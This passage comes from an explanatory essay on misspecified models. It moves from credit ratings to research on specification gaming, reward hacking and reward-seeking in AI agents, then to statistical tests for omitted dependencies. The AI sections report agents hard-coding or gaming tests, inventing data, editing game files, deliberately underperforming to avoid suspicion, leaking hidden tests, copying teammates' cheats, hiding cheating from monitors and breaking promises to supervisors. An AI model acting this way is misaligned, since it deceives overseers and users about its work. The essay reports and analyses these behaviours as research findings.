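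The surveillance team used a measure of correlation that was on average 15% higher, and graded the underlying debts a third of a notch lower. These differences raised the expected loss in the AAA scenario by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of 32.5%. The larger the increase, the more likely the AAA tranches were to be downgraded later, so the surveillance team had been more accurate. By its figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that no longer qualified for that rating, yet the agency had not downgraded those tranches.

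The surveillance team also worked later, when managers had bought more of the loans and the market may have changed. Griffin and Tang still found differences when they looked at pools that were already complete and at deals from before 2007. These results are consistent with the wish to win business having influenced the ratings team's assumptions. But the agency did not assign analysts to the teams at random, so differences in skill or information could explain some of the gap.

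Leniency alone is unlikely to explain the scale of the collapse. If the AAA tranches had deserved BBB on average, most should have avoided default, because even BBB− bonds default at a rate of only about 0.75% a year by Fitch's historical figures. Yet by July 2009, 35% of the AAA ratings in Griffin and Tang's first study had fallen to CC or D, the bottom of the scale. Either the model's inputs were badly wrong, or an extremely rare disaster had occurred. The president of the rating agency Standard & Poor's told Congress in 2008 that virtually no one had anticipated what was happening. Griffin and Tang argue against the rare-disaster explanation by citing research showing that market prices in 2003–2005 implied losses of 35% on an index of company debt once in 763 years.

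Ratings and defaults do not show what the analysts believed, because an analyst who sincerely believed that house prices would keep rising would give the same AAA ratings as one who merely found that belief convenient. The US Securities and Exchange Commission examined more than two million emails from the agencies, and according to Griffin and Tang, the evidence of misconduct amounted to little more than a few embarrassing messages.

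## Specification gaming by AI agents

Specification gaming is easier to trace to a cause in AI agents than in the credit boom. Researchers can run the same agent thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions, but they cannot rerun the boom with different incentives. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over several steps, such as driving a simulated car or writing and testing code. Its designers usually score it on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Their model is their belief about what produces a high score, for example that code passes its tests only when it is correct. A search for high scores can exploit whatever that model leaves out.

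### A car that stopped on the ramp

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied reinforcement learning agents in four simulated settings: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained agents on each, then scored the agents on the true reward, which represented what the designers wanted. They repeated this with neural networks of different sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the setting.

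In one traffic task, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slightly slowed the other cars. Agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp, so the other drivers did not have to brake.

Suppose there are ten cars. If the tenth merges, all ten travel at 80 km/h. If it stops instead, nine travel at 90 and one at 0, for an average of 81. The second plan scores higher on the proxy, average speed, although one passenger never arrives. The designers had treated average speed as a measure of everyone's progress, but it also depends on which cars get onto the highway.

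For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, the agent switched to a different strategy at a certain network size, and the proxy reward rose quickly while the true reward dropped suddenly. Tests on smaller networks therefore gave little warning. A larger network can carry out more policies, so the search covers more of them.

In the COVID-19 simulation, one proxy left out political opposition to restrictions. Larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals filled, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But the public might not have accepted restrictions before it saw an outbreak.

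The insulin case is more debatable. The proxy measured medical risk, while the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient short of money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive. A patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the proxy.

Agents with finer control or longer training also did worse on the true reward. Finer control of the car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth flying, longer training raised both rewards at first, but then the true reward fell.

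Some proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more.

Most of the bad proxies would have passed a simple check for positive correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation only in the merging-car task with the average-speed proxy. In the other cases the correlation was positive, although it was somewhat lower for the agents that did best on the proxy than early in training. A proxy can therefore track the true reward across most of an agent's behaviour and still rank the best policies in the wrong order.

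### Language models and the scores they game

Most newer experiments test agents built on language models, which are neural networks trained on text and often trained further by reinforcement learning. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes tests of these models in eight settings, including easy and hard versions of the coding task. In each setting, an agent can raise its score in a way that the designers or users would not want.

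| Setting | How an agent can game it | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Send the rating link mainly to friendly customers | Ratings depend on who receives the link |
| Data entry | Invent a summary of a missing article | An invented answer can have the right format |
| Email assistant | Hide an email that recommends a rival assistant | The user's opinion depends on what the assistant shows them |
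| Sales | Log an invalid sale to reach a quota | The total depends on what the agent chooses to record |
| Coding | Write code that passes a faulty test | Code can pass every test only by giving a wrong output |
| Multiple choice, marked answer | Pick a wrong answer that the grader favours | The grader's key contains an error |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Pick an undesirable action that earns a high reward | The reward ignores whether anyone wants the action |

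In two of the settings, the researchers measured gaming by comparing matched cases. For example, if a customer-service agent withholds the rating link from 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is the difference, 20%. An agent that sometimes forgets the link at random would score about zero.

Every leading system tested gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Still, in one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the file for one article was empty, read the script that would check its work, and then invented a summary in the required format.

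To test whether training causes gaming, the researchers compared four pairs of systems, each a language model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained version gamed more in every pair, with the rate rising by 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones.

Coding tasks were common in the training, which may have rewarded similar tricks directly. Anthropic has said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 writes code for specific test cases at least partly because its training rewarded this. Some of the increase may instead reflect greater ability, since the untrained versions had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, and an agent must be able to do the data-entry task before it can game it.

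More reasoning had a weaker effect. All six systems tested at two levels of reasoning effort gamed more at the higher level, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every system had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. So the pattern that Pan and colleagues found with larger networks partly holds for language models, but extra reasoning sometimes leads an agent to reconsider a trick.

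Games provide simpler examples. In a 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, reasoning models asked to win at chess altered the game's files. *Winning at All Cost* (Malmqvist, 2025) reports similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe. OpenAI's o3-mini proposed rewriting the board so that it already had two marks in a row, and some replies proposed changing the rules so that a full board counted as a win. The result was supposed to depend only on legal moves, but it also depended on a record that the player could edit. Some of the published replies came from versions of the task labelled "creative" and "evil", so the request may have encouraged them. Both games are artificial, and neither shows how often an agent would alter files in ordinary work.

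Developers and outside evaluators have found gaming in more realistic tests too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the system hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR recorded the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had evaluated with that set-up. Anthropic described another case in a system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Both tests relied on the agent being unable to see the answers.

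Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes specification gaming as routine in current systems. Its examples are writing the expected test outputs into the code, training on the test data and playing down problems.

### Whether the agents misunderstood their instructions

Some of these agents may have done what they thought the user wanted. If the instructions say that a program will check the format of every answer, an agent may conclude that a plausible guess is better than a blank. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* acknowledges that its tasks may contain unnoticed ambiguities. But it points out that in most settings at least one system rarely gamed the score, so the instructions were clear enough for some systems to follow.

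They also tried two changes to the instructions. In the three settings with an impossible task, they told the agent that it could stop or skip the task. This sharply reduced gaming by OpenAI's and xAI's systems, but the other systems' rates stayed the same or rose slightly. In data entry, gaming fell below 3% for every system except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. The change worked less well in the coding settings.

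The other change was an explicit ban on the specific trick, such as "do not hard-code test cases". It reduced gaming by every system except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, gaming fell almost to zero, which suggests that many agents had either failed to infer that the sales were off limits or ignored that limit until it was explicit. The ban made less difference in the coding settings. Bans are likely to reduce gaming less in real use, because designers can ban only the tricks they have thought of.

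In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) traced much of the cheating in one experiment to a single sentence. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to get past the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work.

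The team instructions contained an extra sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The sentence changes how agents behave, even though designers might regard it as a neutral description of the system.

This result partly supports the objection, because an agent could read the sentence as permission that overrides the rule. But agents still cheated when the instructions were clearer. In a later experiment, agents saw a teammate's accepted cheat, and some also saw a note admitting that the test was faulty. With the note, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and for two newer OpenAI systems, from 61% to 32% (GPT-5.6 Terra) and from 95% to 81% (GPT-5.6 Luna). Misunderstanding therefore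 explains some of the cheating, but how much depends on the system.

### How one accepted cheat spreads

Evaluators usually test agents one at a time, which treats an agent's behaviour as independent of what other agents do. Vaid tested that assumption in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents in a team could open a shared record showing the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

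A single example had most of the effect:

| System | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Agents might copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because it shows them how to pass a test that no correct code can pass. The evidence supports both explanations. When one added line told agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same. That drop suggests that permission matters, as does the effect of the acceptance sentence on agents who had seen no cheat. But copying remained common at 68%, which suggests that many agents used the code simply because it worked.

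Catching a cheat gives only partial protection if the record still shows other agents how to do it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record copied it, even though the record nearly always marked it as rejected.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

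Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

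Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were then given a new problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this, but the ranking of systems may not hold elsewhere. Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results show how easily cheating can spread in such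 teams, but not how often it starts in teams at work.

### Behaviour that depends on what the grader rewards

Developers train an agent by rewarding good behaviour, hoping it learns to behave well for its own sake. It may instead learn to work out what the grader, the automated process that scores its output, will reward. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking. Both kinds of agent behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

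Højmark and colleagues, from the evaluator Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what language models believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other set, the two preferences are the other way round.
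2. They trained one copy of the language model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and measured how differently they behaved.

The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with someone else's. If they said only that the grader likes double quotation marks, a system might infer that users like them too and use them to please users. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable system might not believe it or might realise it was being tested.

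The main subjects were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run. In one test, the system has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, and it can finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

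When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking a promise about doubled at the early checkpoint and rose almost 70-fold at the late one. The late checkpoint's gain in honesty therefore depended on expecting the grader to reward honesty. A developer who tested the late checkpoint only while it expected a reward for honesty would have seen it keep 91% of its promises.

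Training increased o3's sensitivity to the grader more than its general suggestibility. Højmark and colleagues tested this by teaching o3 checkpoints about harmless matters of coding style and setting various authorities against one another. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law, but there was little change when the conflict did not involve the grader.

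Learning to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues also measured an average shift of 33 percentage points towards the grader's preference in gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The average shift was 86 points in a version of the model that others had trained to game its tests.

Other developers' systems have shown signs of the same tendency. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that it was aware of the grader in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing its internal representation of the grader changed the system's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than the monitoring because it shows that the representation affected what the system did.

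The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so they do not show how the released o3 behaves. The documents may also have favoured one authority in ways the researchers did not notice. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open language model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. An Olmo 3 pair also showed the smallest increase in gaming, 32%, among the four pairs in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Its starting version had already learned from reasoning written by two other reasoning models, which may have left less room for change.

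### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training AI agents on varied tasks should keep them from relying on the quirks of any one task, much as randomised conditions do for circuits. But every training task has a grader, so agents can score better on all of them by learning to work out what the grader rewards.

*Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this effect. Let p be the probability that an agent reasons about its reward on a given attempt. Let s be its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is then

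ps + (1 − p)l

Suppose p is 0.01, s is 0.8 and l is 0.5. Raising p by 0.01 adds 0.003 to the expected reward, while raising l by 0.01 adds 0.0099. With a single task, training therefore mostly improves the specific skill, and l may catch up with s before reward-seeking becomes common.

Suppose there are 100 such tasks, and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over between them but the specific skills do not. Raising p by 0.01 adds 0.003 on every task, or 0.3 in total, while raising l by 0.01 on one task still adds only 0.0099. The shared habit therefore gets about 30 times as much reinforcement as any one specific skill, so it can become dominant before the specific skills are strong enough to compete.

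In this model, reward-seeking can come to dominate however rare it is at the start, if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is, the more tasks this takes. But this result assumes that reasoning about reward initially earns more reward than honest skills do and carries over more easily between tasks. Many honest skills, such as arithmetic or careful reading, also carry over.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about how traits spread are still mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers numbers to test them with. The researchers tried it on several training set-ups and language models. The o3 results fit the idea that varied training favours reward-seeking, but they do not show that variety was the cause, because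 the later checkpoints had also had more training.

### Approval as a model of what users want

Developers cannot write a test for every quality they want in an answer, so they also train language models on human feedback. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to score well with that network. The second network is a model of the user, and it is misspecified if people's approval depends on something other than how good the answer is for them.

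Suppose reviewers approve every correct answer and every wrong answer whose error they miss. A plainly written system is right 80% of the time, and reviewers miss 40% of its errors, so they approve 88% of its answers. A more persuasive system is right only 70% of the time, but reviewers miss 80% of its errors, so they approve 94%. Training on approval favours the second system. Hiring more reviewers of the same kind would give more precise estimates of the two approval rates, but the second system's rate would still be higher.

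People tend to like answers that agree with them, and language models trained on human preferences tend to give answers that match users' views, which is known as sycophancy. Because reviewers usually judge an answer as soon as they read it, advice that causes trouble later can still earn a good rating.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites two 2024 papers as evidence that language models can learn to deceive the people who grade them. Williams, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied manipulation and deception in systems optimised for user feedback. Wen and colleagues reported that training on feedback teaches language models to mislead people.

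The evidence in Wen and colleagues' paper, which came from a question-answering task and a programming task, is disputed. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* points to problems in the experimental set-up and reports a failed attempt to replicate the result in the only setting tested. The programming task also rewarded code for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than for winning human approval, so it may show how agents game weak tests but is poor evidence about human feedback.

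The customer-service and email settings are clearer because each tests one influence on approval. The average rating depends on which customers the agent asks, and a user's opinion of an assistant depends on whether the assistant lets them hear about a better one. These tests can show that an agent will exploit such an influence, but not how often this happens with real customers, because language models played the customers and the emails were invented.

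Cases from real use are less controlled. Pan and colleagues cite research on YouTube, where engineers could not easily measure users' well-being and relied on figures such as watch time instead. By their account, this led YouTube to put too much weight on watch time, which harmed user satisfaction, and to recommend extreme political content. Watch time depends on satisfaction, but also on whatever else keeps people watching. Pan and colleagues mention the case only as motivation and did not test it, and the case alone does not show how users would have fared with a different measure.

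In 2025, OpenAI published an account of how GPT-4o, a model used in its deployed chatbot, had also become sycophantic. This case is closer to the laboratory cases than YouTube is, because the system's own answers earned the approval.

### Training against gaming

The most obvious remedy is to penalise gaming during training, but this can teach a system to hide it. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor could detect cheating on coding tasks from an agent's written reasoning. When the researchers added the monitor's output to the training reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. The monitor had worked because the reasoning showed what the agent was going to do, but it stopped showing this once it affected the reward. The Lucas critique describes the same problem in economics, where equations fitted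 to past behaviour can stop holding once they are used to set policy.

Penalising only an agent's final actions can have a similar result. In a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, which Vaid also describes, this led to concealed cheating that carried over to new tasks.

Developers can also repair the tests and rewards as they find each trick, or give automated judges more detailed marking criteria. Another method, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions to request or permit the trick. An agent that uses the trick is then following instructions, so training does not reward it for disobeying them. Højmark and colleagues describe the benefit as partial and note that the method can still have undesirable effects on behaviour elsewhere.

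Reward-seeking may be hard to train away. If an agent does whatever it thinks the grader rewards, penalising a trick may only teach it that this particular grader dislikes that trick. In a study by Schoen and colleagues (2025), training against misbehaviour carried over significantly less well to new situations when the system was more aware of its graders.

There is some evidence that further training can have a more lasting effect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a language model for about 30 minutes and kept adjusting the method to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods significantly reduced all ten and beat those of 28 experienced human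 researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

These agents were searching for methods that achieved high benchmark scores, so they could have found ones that improved the scores and nothing else. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested the resulting language models on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for and in simulated multi-turn conversations. The improvements carried over to both, and to language models up to 4.7 times as large.

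## Tests that reveal a missing dependency

Chen and colleagues checked their results on a separate benchmark, but many tests for a missing dependency take less work. The easiest use only records that the planner already produces.

### Comparing predictions with results

The evaluator can start by executing the planner's chosen plans and measuring the prediction gap. A positive gap on its own is weak evidence of a missing dependency, because the optimizer's curse produces one even when the model omits nothing. The evaluator also has to work out how much of a gap would come from noise alone.

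Suppose a planner repeatedly picks the option with the highest estimate from three equally good options. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator measures outcomes exactly. The gap by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its outcome is then the highest of three random errors, which averages 0.85 and has a standard deviation of about 0.75. Over 25 decisions, the mean gap has a standard error of 0.75/√25 = 0.15. A mean gap of 2.0 would be more than seven standard errors above 0.85, so noise of this size could not explain it.

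Larger noise could also produce a mean gap of about 2.0, if the errors had a standard deviation of 2.4. So could a wider search, since the highest of 9,000 independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 averages about 3.8. The evaluator should therefore also execute some plans drawn at random from those the planner considered. Their gaps show how large the model's errors usually are, and whether its predictions are too optimistic for all plans or only for the recommended ones. In the van example, the gap averages 173 van-minutes over the 21 possible splits, but it is 600 for the split the software chose.

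The evaluator can also repeat the search, with more effort each time, and execute each resulting plan. If the predicted score keeps improving while the real score gets worse, the planner is exploiting its model. Tian and colleagues' adversarial rate is one such test.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, made both comparisons with learned world models in simulated robot tasks. On PushT, a search four times larger raised successes with DINO-WM from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, the larger search with DINO-WM lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 problems, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With another model, JEPA-WM, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

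Jia and colleagues then had DINO-WM choose among 30 plans copied from earlier demonstrations of Metaworld tasks. On 95% of the problems, at least one of the 30 plans worked. DINO-WM chose a working plan on 50%, hardly better than the 45% for a random pick. When they applied the same scoring rule to the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones, the rule picked a working plan on 80%, so the poor choices were due mainly to the predictions.

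A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. To separate the two causes, Jia and colleagues had the model score a plan that they knew would work. If this plan scored better than every plan the planner had tried, the search was too weak. If a tried plan scored at least as well, the model was at fault. On PushT, the search was too weak in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures. On Metaworld, the model was at fault in all 67 failures. When they kept the PushT tasks the same but stored the model's numbers less precisely, the share of failures due to the model rose from 22% to 91%, so the result depends on the model as well as the task.

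The diagnosis requires a working plan for every problem, and its result depends on that plan and on the recorded candidates. All of these comparisons also require outcomes, so they can't detect a delayed harm until it occurs.

### Errors that follow a pattern

A large prediction gap shows that something is wrong with the model but not what. The next step is to check whether the errors depend on anything the model leaves out, such as the weather, the season or who was on duty. Errors from a complete model should be unrelated to all of these.

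The planner's own action is often the most useful variable to check, because it is always recorded and a model that omits its effects is open to the Lucas critique.

The dispatcher could have run this test with little delay to the vans. Suppose that on 36 mornings the dispatcher tosses a coin to decide whether to send 4 or 6 vans by road A instead of 5. The model predicts 20 minutes every time, but the true averages are 18 and 22. If other causes make the time vary between mornings with a standard deviation of 3 minutes, the test gives an estimate of about 2 minutes per extra van, with a standard error of 0.5. Each test morning takes 2 van-minutes more than the best split, for a total of 72, compared with the 450 van-minutes that the software's plan lost on its first morning.

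*MA-SBI* (2026) applies the same idea to scientific simulators. It takes an outside record that the simulator doesn't use and measures how much of the simulator's error the record can account for. The share was 70% for an epidemic model and 75% for real COVID-19 data paired with a record of government responses. The method also requires that the record account for less than 10% of the variation in the simulator's own output. Otherwise the record might be predicting something the simulator already includes.

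This test misses any influence that nobody recorded or that never varied. It can also raise false alarms. An evaluator who checks 100 irrelevant variables at the usual 5% level should expect about five to look important. A real pattern may also have another cause, for instance if the dispatcher tends to send more vans by road A when it rains, though the coin toss rules that out.

### Specification tests

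Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, formally tests for errors in a model's form by comparing two estimates of the same quantity. One is as precise as possible if the model is right but biased if it is wrong, while the other is less precise but unbiased either way. If the model is right, the two should differ only by chance.

Suppose a delivery firm wants to know how many more parcels it delivers for each extra courier. An analyst who uses every day's records gets 12, with a standard error of 0.6. But the analyst's model leaves out the fact that managers roster more couriers when they expect a busy day. On some days the firm set the roster by lottery, and those days give an estimate of 8, with a standard error of 1.0. The variance of the difference is 1.0² − 0.6² = 0.64, so its standard error is 0.8. The difference of 4 is five standard errors, so the analyst should reject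 the model.

The variances can be subtracted because of a result about correlation. Hausman's 1976 working paper proves that the most precise unbiased estimate must be uncorrelated with its difference from any other unbiased estimate. If the two were correlated, an analyst could combine them into an even more precise unbiased estimate, which is impossible.

If the firm had held only a few lotteries, the standard error of the second estimate might have been 4.0. The difference of 4 would then be about one standard error, and the test would not reject the model. Hausman distinguishes this case from one where both the difference and its standard error are small. Failure to reject is evidence for the model only in the second case, because in the first the test has little power. The test also misses any omission that biases both estimates equally.

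White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, developed tests for misspecification that do not need a second source of data. Maximum likelihood, a standard estimation method, chooses the parameters that make the data most probable. White showed that a misspecified model's estimates still converge to definite values as data accumulate, so stable estimates are no evidence that a model is right.

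White's tests compare two measures of how much the data reveal about a parameter. One is how sharply the likelihood peaks, and the other is how much its slope varies between observations. The two agree if the model is correct. Suppose a model describes travel times as normally distributed around an unknown mean, with a variance of 4. The sharpness of the peak gives 1/4 per observation. The variation in the slope gives the real variance divided by 16, which is also 1/4 if the real variance is 4. If a drawbridge that the model omits raises the real variance to 8, the second measure rises to 1/2 and no longer matches the first, which reveals the error.

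This comparison stops working if the model estimates the variance from the data. The estimate then rises to 8 because it includes the drawbridge's effect as noise, and the two figures agree again.

*When Noise Estimation Hides Basis Misspecification in Repeated Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) tests models that reconstruct a hidden field from indirect measurements, using a limited set of patterns, while also estimating the noise. Across 31 increasingly misspecified cases, the share of the true field that fell inside the models' error ranges dropped from 85% to 33%. The share of the measurements inside their error ranges stayed near its intended level throughout, so an evaluator who checked only the measurements would have missed the problem.

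The paper also tests for structure hidden in the apparent noise. The test works well when the omission affects the measurements in a few directions, but an omission that affects all directions equally looks exactly like noise. Across 98 settings of the second kind, the median detection rate was 4.5%, about the same as the false-alarm rate. Between these extremes the test was fairly robust. In one setting, it still detected 80% of omissions until they were spread over more than 83% of the directions.

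High detection rates on benchmarks can mislead when the benchmark errors are large. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025), the misspecified benchmark problems had errors between ten and ten thousand times as large as the smallest ones the test could reliably detect. The paper also finds that larger samples make detection easier, while more free parameters make it harder.

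### Comparing real data with simulated data

In a posterior predictive check, a statistician fits a model, uses it to simulate many new data sets, and checks whether the real data would look unusual among them. The result depends on which feature the statistician chooses to compare. For example, a model of travel times can reproduce the average perfectly and still miss that every Friday is slow.

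The check also tends to be too lenient, because it uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Suppose travel times double halfway through the year. The dispatcher fits a constant average to the whole year's log, simulates new logs, and finds that their averages match the real one, which they must because the fitted average came from that log. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) describes how using the data twice hides misspecification.

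*Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) proposes fitting the model to one part of the data and comparing its simulations with the rest. If the dispatcher fits the model to the first half of the year and checks it against the second, the change is obvious. If the dispatcher splits the mornings at random, both halves have the same average and the check on averages passes again. Fitting the model to less data may also reduce the power of the check, as *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) points out.

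*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025), a review, describes a broader test that trains a classifier to tell simulated data from real data, so nobody has to choose a feature. If the classifier succeeds, the model fails to reproduce something in the real data, although it may not be obvious what.

None of these checks would have saved the dispatcher from the narrow road, because the model described every morning in the log correctly.

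### Changing something that should not matter

When the records contain too little variation, an evaluator can create some. They can hold fixed a part that should have no effect, as Thompson did by clamping cells in the tone detector, or change a condition that the designer's model treats as irrelevant.

Using *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks scored from 0 to 100, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent's score can depend on its time limit even when it finishes early. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on an aircraft design task when told it had eight hours instead of four. No run reached its limit, and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The agent read the deadline early and paced its work to fit.

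Another system, GLM-5.3, worked for the same amount of time and scored the same on this task whether it had eight hours or sixteen. The time limit can therefore change which agent looks best. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at an eighth of the full limit or less, but trailed it by 10 at the full limit.

An evaluator can also plant loopholes to test whether an agent will use them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds loopholes whose use a program can verify, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's behaviour counts as gaming. This method cannot reveal loopholes that nobody has noticed.

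Interventions give the most direct evidence of a dependency, but there are too many to try them all. With 20 conditions, an evaluator can change each one alone in 20 tests. Changing every pair takes another 190 tests, and changing every group of three takes another 1,140. Some dependencies appear only when several conditions change together. In Thompson's circuit, for example, some cells seemed dispensable until the program had clamped them all.

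### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Often nobody can carry out a plan or experiment with it before choosing it. Evaluators may then check whether several models agree about the plan, or use a novelty score to measure how much it differs from past data. Both checks can detect sparse data, but novelty scores barely helped Tian and colleagues, and models that omit the same dependency will agree on the wrong answer.

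*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which more data would not help. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises in proportion to the dose until the dose reaches 99% of the maximum, then falls steeply to zero. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to unlimited data from randomly assigned doses. The line's typical error is only about 6% of the highest benefit. But an analyst who uses the line to choose a dose will choose the maximum, where the line predicts 99.5% of the highest benefit and the real benefit is zero. Splitting the data and fitting a hundred lines would not reveal the error, because all hundred would give the same prediction.

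Bastani and colleagues also studied a realistic case, the assignment of refugees to places to settle. Other researchers had estimated that using a prediction model to choose these assignments could raise refugees' employment by 22–75%. Bastani and colleagues simulated a similar population in which employment depended on the person and the place, but no place suited some people better than others. Because every place was filled, no assignment could beat a random one. They trained three types of model on 33,000 simulated refugees and used each to choose assignments and predict the gain. The models passed the usual checks of accuracy and calibration, but the predicted gains were as high as about 60%.

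They then retrained the models on 250 resampled versions of the data and re-evaluated the same assignments. The false gain was at least as large as before with LASSO regression, and smaller but still large with boosted decision trees. It almost disappeared with a type of random forest, although that method gave large errors in other simulations.

This matters beyond refugee policy. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used an estimated model to improve a decision. Of these, 53 also used a model to calculate the benefit, and 35 used the same model for both.

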